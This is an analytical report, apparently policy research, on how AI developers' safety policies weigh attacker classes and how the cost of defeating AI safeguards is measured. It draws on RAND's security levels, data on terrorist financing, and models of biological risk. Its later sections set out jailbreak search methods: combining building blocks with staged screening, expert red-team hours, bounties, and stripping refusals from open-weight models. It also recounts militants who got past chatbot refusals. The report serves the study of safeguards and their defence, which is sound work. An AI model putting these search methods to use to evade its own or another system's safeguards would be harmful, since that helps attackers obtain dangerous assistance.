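AI developers have begun to include classes of attacker in their policies on when to release a model. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, links each dangerous ability to the people it might help and the protection it requires.

One threshold is reached when AI can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI show that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security measures against opportunistic theft.

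For AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, the policy calls for protection against a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from the best universities. Such a team should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to steal the weights. Anthropic thinks protecting the weights this well would probably take security roughly equal to RAND's level four.

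The broadest class of attackers applies where AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It covers every user, "including those backed by top-tier states", and malicious insiders, even the company's chief executive. Yet the policy again recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level four, which RAND designed to stop standard operations by leading institutions. Those institutions' top-priority operations belong to level five, and RAND says only that a level-five system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

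These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own. Against the well-resourced team, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses against people with basic training, and to extend them to more kinds of request. The higher standard for stopping such a team appears only in the industry-wide recommendation. For the broadest threshold, the company plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

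Evidence about the higher tiers is also harder to get. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company rewards for reporting them. Anthropic thought this could help it stay ahead even of state-sponsored groups with large teams, and it declared the goal complete in October 2026. However, how those outsiders compare with a state's team remains a matter of judgement.

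### What one scale leaves out

RAND describes its levels as "thresholds along a continuum" rather than distinct kinds of attacker. A gang of 40 people with $3 million falls between levels three and four, so it may be able to do some of what RAND rates as infeasible at level three. This is a small problem if readers remember that the boundaries are approximate. Combining skill, money and access into one number causes larger problems.

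The novice in the sample safety case by Clymer and colleagues has little or no experience and just under $30,000. That budget puts the novice above RAND's level two, but the novice's skill may fall below level one, which assumes some professional expertise in information security. Anthropic's well-resourced team is also hard to place. Its budget of millions of dollars would put it at level four, but its members are trained scientists who may know no more about breaking into networks than an amateur does. RAND's levels mostly measure skill in computer security, and skill in one field doesn't carry over to another.

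Access fits the tiers least well. Level three contains criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. A senior researcher who wants to steal a model may have almost no money and no hacking tools, but can already open the files. RAND scores the level by whichever member is best at each method, so the 4 for bribery may describe a syndicate and the 3 for direct physical access may describe an employee. A reader worried only about terrorists cannot tell from the table what terrorists can do.

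RAND groups these actors because defending against one takes about as much investment as defending against another, even though the measures only partly overlap. Security level three combines all the measures, so it should protect a company against every kind of attacker in the group. This grouping suits a defender who has to plan for all of them, but someone estimating how many people a defence excludes needs to consider each kind separately, because a measure that stops a syndicate may not stop an insider. Companies that stop at security level two have no protection designed for insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that stage.

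The skill component may also be changing quickly. RAND marked seven of the 38 methods, including social engineering and password cracking, as likely to change very fast. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, compares AI agents with humans at hacking and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. It adds that future tests will probably need defenders who detect and fight the attack, because simpler exercises are now too easy for the agents. If software can supply expertise, a person with $1,000 and several days may be able to run an operation that the 2024 experts would have placed at a higher level.

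The alternatives to a single scale also have drawbacks. A full description of every attacker's money, skill, tools, access and motives would be more accurate, but two companies would struggle to use it to compare their security. RAND points out that general security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements, and that organisations can then reach very different ideas of good protection against the same attacker. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but the theft of a dangerous AI model could harm everyone else. Anthropic's policy, which now asks for strong arguments that a system is safe instead of assigning fixed safety levels, raises the same difficulty. The company concedes that one developer's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's.

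Another advantage of a single scale is that it tends to err on the safe side. Each score represents the most capable actor at a level, so the table tends to overstate what the others there can do. The 1996 estimate for custom chips also erred on the safe side, but the extra protection is a greater burden here because strict security slows a company's researchers. RAND advises a company that knows more about its likely attackers to start from the level that fits them best and adapt its defences where they differ.

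## Who are the actors at each budget, and how many are there?

RAND gave each of its tiers a budget, from $1,000 for an amateur to $1 billion for a state's most important operations. These budgets define the tiers and do not record what any group has spent. A defender who claims that an attack costs too much for terrorists needs to compare its cost with the sums terrorists have raised, most of which become public only after arrests and trials.

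### Terrorist cells

Oftedal (2015), in *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, used court documents and press reports to estimate what 40 jihadi (militant Islamist) cells spent on plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Three plots cost less than $100, four cost $100 to $1,000, 20 cost $1,000 to $10,000, five cost $10,000 to $20,000, and three cost more. The authorities stopped another three before the plotters spent anything, and there was too little evidence to estimate the cost of the last two.

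Without those five, 27 of the remaining 35 plots (77%) cost less than $10,000. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' sample safety case has just under $30,000, enough to pay for at least 32 of the 35.

The estimates cover travel, training, weapons, materials, transport and rented premises, but not the plotters' food and housing. For plots that the authorities broke up, the estimates include only the money already spent, so a finished attack would have cost more. The cells also relied on training camps and propaganda that larger networks abroad had paid for, so their spending is closer to a marginal cost than to the full cost of creating a terrorist cell from nothing.

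The attackers who spent the least used knives or an axe, and one weapon cost about $3. They killed few people, if any, but still attracted press coverage, which is often much of what terrorists want. A defender who considers only casualties may therefore underestimate attacks that cost a few dollars.

Even these modest sums were a burden for some plotters. Oftedal found explicit references to a lack of money in almost a third of the cases. Saajid Badat, who was supposed to blow up an airliner in 2001, said he had agreed to bring the bomb to Britain only because al-Qaida paid for a plane ticket he could not afford. Several members of a network that planned to attack the US embassy in Paris could not pay for the journey to Afghanistan for training. Oftedal acknowledges that some may have exaggerated their money troubles to excuse themselves, but an extra few thousand dollars in costs would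 probably have been an obstacle for several cells.

Planned attacks could be much more expensive than completed ones. Al-Qaida set a $50,000 limit for the planned embassy attack. In 2004 Dhiren Barot, who led a cell in Britain, estimated that a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material, would cost £70,000, or about $128,000. The authorities stopped both plots at the planning stage.

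The figures are accurate only to within about a factor of two. *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018), from IEMed, a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, puts the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings at $10,000, while Oftedal puts it above $20,000. The IEMed article gives about $14,000 for the 2005 London bombings.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than any of these cells. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its net worth may have reached $1.5 billion. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) drew on interviews with the cult's former leaders, some on death row. Bleek, who took part in the early stages of that project, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had millions of dollars for unconventional weapons and was willing to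 spend them.

The cult got almost nothing from its work on biological weapons. After it lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, on which it had also spent millions, its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered followers to obtain botulinum toxin. Danzig's team estimates that they made about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin. They released large amounts near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and neither did the mice they tested it on. In 1993 the cult released 10 to 20 tonnes of a slurry that it intended as an anthrax weapon. Neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

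Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism, and that it would probably have failed at several later stages if it had. The cult's head of biological weapons had studied veterinary medicine and pursued a doctorate in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. Danzig likewise said in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the website of CNAS, the think tank that published the study, that biological work needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. With the same money, the cult made sarin, a nerve gas, and killed at least a dozen people in the subway.

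The cult also lost time and opportunities because of its secrecy. It avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared that the authorities could trace an order. When police arrested three of its leaders for a land fraud in late 1990, members thought a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities, although the police did not know the facilities existed. The cult trusted only about a dozen people with its crimes, so it could make little use of the talents of its other members, who often did not know what they were working on.

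Asahara concluded that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like Aum away from more effective weapons. Bleek is less reassured by the cult's failure, which owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. A more competent group might do better. Aum also kept trying after repeated failures, so a defender could not have relied on the cult losing interest.

### Gangs and states

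Criminal groups keep their accounts private, but in 2022 someone leaked internal chats from Conti, a gang that locked organisations' files and demanded payment to release them. The chats showed that Conti ran much like an ordinary company, with monthly salaries, managers and recruiters. Such a gang pays salaries whether or not it attacks a particular victim, so the cost of one more attack is low, and dividing the payroll by the number of victims would overstate it.

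Unknown software flaws also have prices. Brokers have publicly offered more than $1 million for a reliable way to take over a phone, and they resell such methods mainly to governments. These offers show what it costs to buy a flaw, which may be well above or below the cost of finding one.

RAND's tiers give a rough scale for states, but only for the direct cost of single operations. The table lists the recorded and planned spending of real groups alongside RAND's definitions.

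| Actor | Date | Amount | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with a knife or an axe | 2010 | From about $3 | Press coverage, no large-scale casualties | Oftedal |
| 20 of 40 jihadi cells in Europe | 1994–2013 | $1,000–$10,000 each | Mixed | Oftedal |
| London bombers | 2005 | About $14,000 | 52 people killed | IEMed |
| Madrid bombers | 2004 | $10,000, or more than $20,000 | More than 190 people killed | IEMed; Oftedal |
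| Plan to attack the US embassy in Paris | 2001 | Up to $50,000 (planned) | Stopped | Oftedal |
| Barot's dirty bomb | 2004 | About $128,000 (planned) | Stopped | Oftedal |
| Criminal syndicate, one operation | 2024 | Up to $1 million | Definition of a tier | RAND |
| Aum Shinrikyo, unconventional weapons | 1990–1995 | Millions of dollars | Biological attacks harmed nobody, sarin killed | Bleek |
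| Leading state institution, standard operation | 2024 | Up to $10 million | Definition of a tier | RAND |
| Leading state institution, top-priority operation | 2024 | Up to $1 billion | Definition of a tier | RAND |

The amounts are not strictly comparable, because the figures for the cells each cover a single plot, while Aum's cover several weapons over about five years. Even so, a few people with $14,000 killed more people in London than Aum's biological programme did with far more money.

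### What the money bought

In Oftedal's study, cells with outside funding tended to plan more expensive attacks. The three most expensive plots were the Madrid bombings, a plan to attack the Christmas market in Strasbourg, and a series of bombings in France in 1995 and 1996, and none of them was entirely self-financed. Six of the seven plots that cost less than $1,000 were self-financed. Cells with outside support may have had more ambitious plans to begin with, or may have expanded their plans to match the money.

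Of the cells that financed themselves entirely, 53% carried out their attacks, compared with 21% of those that received some outside support. Self-financed cells were often smaller and chose simpler attacks, which could account for much of the difference. They also had fewer dealings with people the police might be watching. The US Treasury's programme for tracking international bank transfers helped the authorities prevent or investigate several of the European plots, but such a programme can detect little about a cell that lives on its members' wages.

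Education was no substitute for the right skill either. The cell that left two car bombs in London in June 2007 was strong judged by income and qualifications, since it included doctors and funded itself from legal income. Neither bomb exploded. The next day two members of the cell drove a car into the terminal at Glasgow airport. The car caught fire without exploding, and the only person who died was one of the attackers.

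The doctors and Aum's virologist had scientific training but lacked the particular skill their plans required. A defender who estimates attackers' abilities from their degrees or bank balances would have overrated them. Overrating attackers is a safe error when deciding how strong a defence to build, but assuming that people without degrees or money are harmless is not.

### Counting people who have not attacked

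Historians and police can count known groups. The chronology that Oftedal used, compiled by the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser, lists 123 jihadi plots in Western Europe from 1994 to 2013, about six a year, by 110 cells. Only 40 of those cells left enough evidence for their finances to be studied, and these were generally the more serious ones.

Such a list omits people who considered an attack and gave up, as well as those who decided at the outset that it would cost too much. A cost threshold is supposed to exclude exactly these people. The records therefore cover mainly the attackers whom existing costs did not deter, and are little help in estimating how many more there would be if costs fell.

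Some attacks also go uncounted. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks of 1990 at the time, although the cult released its liquid near some of the most closely guarded places in Japan. A plot that harms nobody can go unrecorded unless the plotters later confess. The undercount is even larger for states, since many of RAND's experts knew of attacks that had never become public.

Counting attacks is also different from counting attackers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which models the risk from cyberattacks, splits the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. A hundred break-ins may be the work of a hundred amateurs or one professional gang. A defence that excludes amateurs would stop nearly all the break-ins in the first case and none in the second, and the total number of attacks is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

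Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and release anthrax or airborne biological weapons, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to US news organisations and politicians in 2001. With so few cases to count, researchers who need a number have to estimate it.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI policy organisation GovAI, estimates how many attempts to start an epidemic to expect each year from lone attackers or very small groups. It divides a population into three groups, then multiplies the size of each group by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory and the share of those people who would try in a given year.

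| Group | People | Share with the skill | People with the skill | Would try in a given year | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 30,000 | 0.3 per million | 0.009 |
| People with a science or engineering degree | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 | 0.03 per million | 0.006 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.01 per million | 0.002 |

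The total is 0.017 attempts a year, or about one every 60 years. The biologists make up less than one in a thousand of the population but account for about half of the expected attempts, because Righetti assumes that a much larger share of them have the skill and that those who have it are ten times as likely to use it as people with a first degree.

The weakest estimates are in the fifth column, which gives how many skilled people per million would try to start an epidemic in a year. Nobody has observed this rate, so Righetti inferred it from past cases, comparable crimes and interviews. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, reached similar overall results, but they were judging the same scarce evidence. The rates may also change with the tools available. In a scenario where AI teaches laboratory skills and helps plan attacks,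 Righetti doubles the rates for the two larger groups, on the view that more people would try if they thought they could succeed, and leaves the biologists' rate unchanged.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology. It argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If so, high costs are holding many of them back, and lowering those costs would be very dangerous, much more so than if few people wanted a catastrophe.

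Past behaviour does not settle the matter. Aum wanted biological weapons and could not make them, which supports the essay. Most of the European cells used ordinary weapons, but they may have preferred them or may have known that anything else was beyond their ability. People seldom attempt what they believe to be impossible, so we would expect few attempts in either case.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

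Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to find out whether the many people with few resources or the handful with a great deal pose the greater biological risk. In the model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises as a harmful or misguided intention, an idea, genetic data, a living organism, testing and release.

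In the model, each actor has a single quantity, power. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. An actor's chance of passing one step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to near certainty for the strongest. The steps are independent, so an actor with chance *s* of passing each step has chance *s*ᴺ of passing all N. The danger from actors at a given level of power is proportional to their number multiplied by *s*ᴺ.

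Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors with a 10% chance at each step and ten strong actors with a 90% chance. If each makes one attempt, the expected successes are:

| Steps | Weak actors | Strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 | 93% |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.2% |

Weak actors start with a thousandfold advantage in numbers, and each step cuts it by a factor of nine. They are still slightly ahead after three steps and well behind after four. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same result in general form. A biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls. A tool that removes whole steps therefore changes which actors the defender should worry about.

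Motive matters at the start of the chain, because only people who intend harm go any further. Powerful actors may have less reason to release a disease that could spread to their own people. If only one of the ten strong actors in the example wanted to attack, weak actors would remain the greater danger through four steps instead of three. A large error about motive therefore shifts the result by one step, while an error about the difficulty of the steps can shift it much further.

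When the steps are unequal, the hardest one matters most. An amateur with a 90% chance at each of five steps and a 1% chance at the sixth has about a 0.6% chance of completing all six. Making the five easy steps certain would raise that only to 1%, while making the sixth as easy as the others would raise it to 53%. An AI system that gives good advice on the five easy stages of a project may therefore add little danger, and a much narrower tool that helps with the hardest stage may add a great deal.

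Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in causing a global catastrophe with a new organism is finding out whether it spreads in the real world. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier steps. On this account, neither biotechnology nor AI makes it much easier, because the missing information has to come from the environment and can't be calculated. If so, only well-funded actors who mean to do harm could succeed.

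Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson's supposed finding that weak actors make up most of the danger. In their abstract, they say nearly the opposite about long chains, so the two papers are closer than they seem. They mainly disagree about how hard the hardest step is, and the evidence on that is slim, since Montague's estimate rests on reasoning about ecosystems, not on measurements. The estimate also applies to new organisms and not to known diseases, which Montague considers less dangerous because doctors already have vaccines, tests or experience with them.

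If Montague is right, governments should put less effort into restricting access for thousands of ordinary biologists and more into finding the few large programmes that could do the work. Such programmes should leave visible traces, but the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people in breach of a treaty the country had signed, and Western governments learned its full scale only after scientists defected.

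In an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Nelson has since warned that AI companies' focus on a lone virus terrorist leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Mauroni quotes the article in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

The model's chief weakness is its single measure of power, which has the same drawback as RAND's single scale. Aum would have ranked high on money and members but seems to have failed at obtaining the organism, one of the early steps. The steps are also probably not independent. Someone with good laboratory skills will tend to do well at several of them, so multiplying the chances of success at each step may understate the danger from skilled individuals.

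### Who uses AI for harm

AI companies can report only the misuse they detect. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that used Claude for most of the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. So even an actor that can afford its own specialists may use a commercial model because it is cheaper or faster.

Until recently, the common view was that AI helped terrorists mainly with propaganda and routine work. The African security magazine ADF (2026) repeats a July 2025 judgement by Adam Hadley, founder of Tech Against Terrorism, which works to disrupt terrorist activity online, that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities". *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

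A field study by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, published in July 2026, found much more practical uses of AI by Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Juelich interviewed 27 former members in 57 sessions. They said that both main factions used AI to identify captured equipment, troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* also mentions logistics and operational security. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

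Juelich wrote, in a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, that the factions' use of the systems was "institutionalized through specialized units and internal training". The factions set up dedicated units to manage the accounts and paid subscriptions, put questions to the systems and pass the answers to commanders. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists trained selected members in person, and one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions up the chain of command.

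Former members described the systems' refusals as manageable. Trained users could often get past them, and when they could not, they asked the foreign trainers for help. The study does not establish whether the same users would succeed against the latest safeguards.

It also doesn't measure uplift. Several former members described stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks, and one former fighter said that AI had taught the group to send 20 men where it had once sent 200. But these are the recollections of 27 people who have left, and there is no record of what the group would have managed without AI. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports 20 attacks by the Islamic State West Africa Province, one of the factions, in 2024 and 92 in 2025. Recruits, weapons, funding or the army's movements could all explain such a rise, and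 the group had already been using AI for some time before the increase.

In one case the advice harmed the group. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* recounts how fighters used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so they could jump over trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. Some former members also said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI has remained conventional. This partly supports Hadley, since the group still fights in the same general way, though it clearly uses AI for more than propaganda.

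The study matters for cost thresholds because a few trained people got past the AI safeguards for the whole faction. Most fighters would count as novices, and many could perhaps not have done it alone. Paid subscriptions, laptops and visiting trainers are presumably cheap for an armed movement that can send 200 men into a single attack. An AI company that bans ten such accounts cannot easily tell whether it has stopped ten people or briefly interrupted one unit that answers questions for hundreds.

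## How is the cost of defeating AI safeguards measured?

Red teams measure the cost of an attack in hours of expert work, dollars spent on using the model, rewards offered to outsiders and, for open-weight models, the computing power needed to remove the safeguards. Each unit leaves out costs that another includes, so the results are hard to compare. Outside red-team tests, former Boko Haram members said that trained users could often get past AI systems' refusals, but nobody timed them.

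### Hours of expert work

In two tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make a leading system answer requests about biological misuse. The first search took only 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. On the system released six months later, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks worked about equally well.

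The 40-fold difference therefore compares the time needed to look up a method with the time needed to invent one. Each figure also comes from a single search, and another expert might have been faster or slower. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The seven-hour figure is for one company's safeguards against biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas. The Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily in other areas, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them.

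In 2026 the Institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with hacking. According to OpenAI, the testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which drew forbidden answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. The Institute could not check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

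For Fable 5, Anthropic reports some attacks that took days. The outside firm Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an existing attack so that a model with nearly the same safeguards would exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. That excludes the time spent creating the attack, which the firm had developed against an earlier version. The firm spent about five more days on another technique without finding a universal jailbreak. A second firm, 10a Labs, tried for about 20 hours to get help with ransomware and failed. A failed search shows only that those people, using those methods, would need more time than they spent.

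### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's dollar figures are the fees an attacker would pay to send requests to a model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums. These can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, along with 500 that an experienced red-teamer had built by hand.

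The requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. To save money, the team first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests per subject. Candidates that worked on at least half were tried on 24 more requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject.

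| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built candidates | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each subject |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each subject |

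The $58 is the average amount spent for each universal jailbreak found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for the random search on Grok 4.5 and about $5,000 for the one on Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the team also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first success. This estimate multiplies the price of a request by the number of requests per candidate and by the number of candidates tried before one succeeds.

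Suppose a request costs 10 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes a first test of eight requests. The attacker then sends 95 more requests for each candidate that passes. The total of 103 is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. Testing a candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests on average, so testing 50 takes 875 requests and costs $87.50. Without the first test, the attacker would send 5,150 requests and pay $515.

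The team's formula also gives a higher cost when the successful candidates are nearly identical, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different tricks.

Calculated this way, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the subject. Without the first test, the estimates rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. How carefully an attacker saves money can therefore change the price by a factor of five to eleven. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

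#### Where the lower bound comes from

If a search finds no universal candidates, it can't give an average cost of finding one. Timm and colleagues instead use a standard statistical rule that if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, at most about three candidates in 1,000 should be universal. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then have to test at least 334 candidates on average, which the team estimates would cost $14,200.

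The bound depends on how much the testers searched. If they had tried 2,000 random candidates and found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled without any change to the model. It also applies only to the kind of candidates they tested. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be the most effective against strong defences but cost much more to run.

The bound of $14,200 also applies to biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini, because none of the random candidates was universal there. The prices of $58 and $278 therefore apply only to chemical, nuclear, explosive and cyber requests. The price of getting help with a biological weapon from either model is different and unknown.

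#### Successes that the graders missed

AI graders decided whether each answer gave real help. The team checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the true successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, one that really worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73% and fail the 75% requirement.

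In biology, the graders missed a third of the true successes, so the bound there is the least reliable of the results. If the misses were spread evenly, a perfect jailbreak would appear to work on only 67% of requests. The misses cannot be spread quite that evenly, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, an older model.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect the ranking, which seems right. A lower bound is more sensitive to them, because one missed universal jailbreak would replace it with an actual price. The team checked 100 answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no true successes that the graders had missed. This is reassuring but indirect evidence about the two models that resisted every attack, because the answers came from their predecessors.

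#### The tools the attacker already has

FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has tools including the building blocks of an attack, a program that combines them, hundreds of test requests and AI graders that recognise a useful answer. The prices exclude the labour of making these tools. Timm and colleagues say that, for an attacker without the tools, the figures can be used to compare the models but do not give an absolute price.

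Skill greatly improves the odds of success. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, and on Gemini the shares were 46% and 2%. An expert would therefore usually succeed within a few tries. But the random search required no judgement about which blocks to combine, so a novice who obtained the whole toolkit could pay close to FAR.AI's price.

### Rewards and computing power

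A company can also offer a reward for a jailbreak and see whether anyone claims it. If skilled people know about the reward and nobody succeeds, finding a jailbreak probably takes more time and effort than the expected winnings are worth to them. So the size of the reward is a rough measure of the cost, as long as the rules let participants attack as a criminal would.

Anthropic ran a jailbreaking competition with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. By 5 June 2026 the public part had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimated at around 1,000 hours of work, or about 36 seconds per attempt. No participant found a universal jailbreak, and two found jailbreaks for single, simpler tasks. The participants attacked an older model with similar safeguards. They had less freedom than real attackers would, because they could not automate their attacks heavily or return to an earlier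 point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them.

A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and produced no successful jailbreak. Anthropic then continued it with hourly pay, partly because the task was difficult and partly to keep the testers interested. Testers who are paid only for success bear the risk of failure, as real attackers do. The change to hourly pay suggests that some skilled people will give up before they reach the limit of their ability, but criminals who expect a large profit may persist longer.

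#### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

The main costs of attacking an open-weight model are the computing power to alter it and the hardware to run it. Basic techniques remove its trained refusals cheaply. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, experts defeated the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended hosted models, and about as fast as those of weakly defended ones.

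Only one person has to alter the model. Anyone else can download the altered copy, so each additional user pays only to run it. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write many of their test requests. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because commercial models often refused.

In its December 2025 report, the Institute put open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. An attacker who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, even at little cost, therefore gets roughly what the leading models could do some months earlier, which may or may not be enough for a given attack.

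Developers use far more computing power to look for weaknesses in their own hosted models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. At the price per GPU-day that Lu gave for factoring RSA-260, this would cost about $2.5 million, though the actual cost was probably lower because the A100 is an older chip. This estimates the developer's spending rather than the price of an attack, since OpenAI tries to fix every weakness it finds and an attacker needs only one that remains.

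### Scoring the finding and the use separately

Hours and dollars say little about how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
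- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill the attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The last two scores separately measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and how hard it is to use. A technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or only a trusted researcher knows it. Ease of weaponisation is scored for an attacker who already has the technique. The score is high if the jailbreak works on the first or second try, and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries.

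The scale also covers skill with AI models and skill in hacking separately, the first under ease of weaponisation and the second under capability gain. If only an expert hacker can tell which of a jailbroken model's many suggestions work, the capability gain is lower, even if the jailbreak is simple.

Anthropic adds up the four scores to set a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the level, for example when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores, so the Log4Shell example rates zero today.

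As with the Common Criteria points, adding the scores lets a low score on one factor offset a high score on another. A dangerous jailbreak known to one honest researcher gets a lower total than the same jailbreak on a public forum. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but the level could rise overnight if the researcher's notes leaked. The rating is therefore reliable only if the information about who knows the technique is current.

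### The dispute over Fable 5

The draft scale followed a dispute about what should count as a serious jailbreak. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for selected partners, Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls the ban the administration's first order to an AI company to restrict a model.

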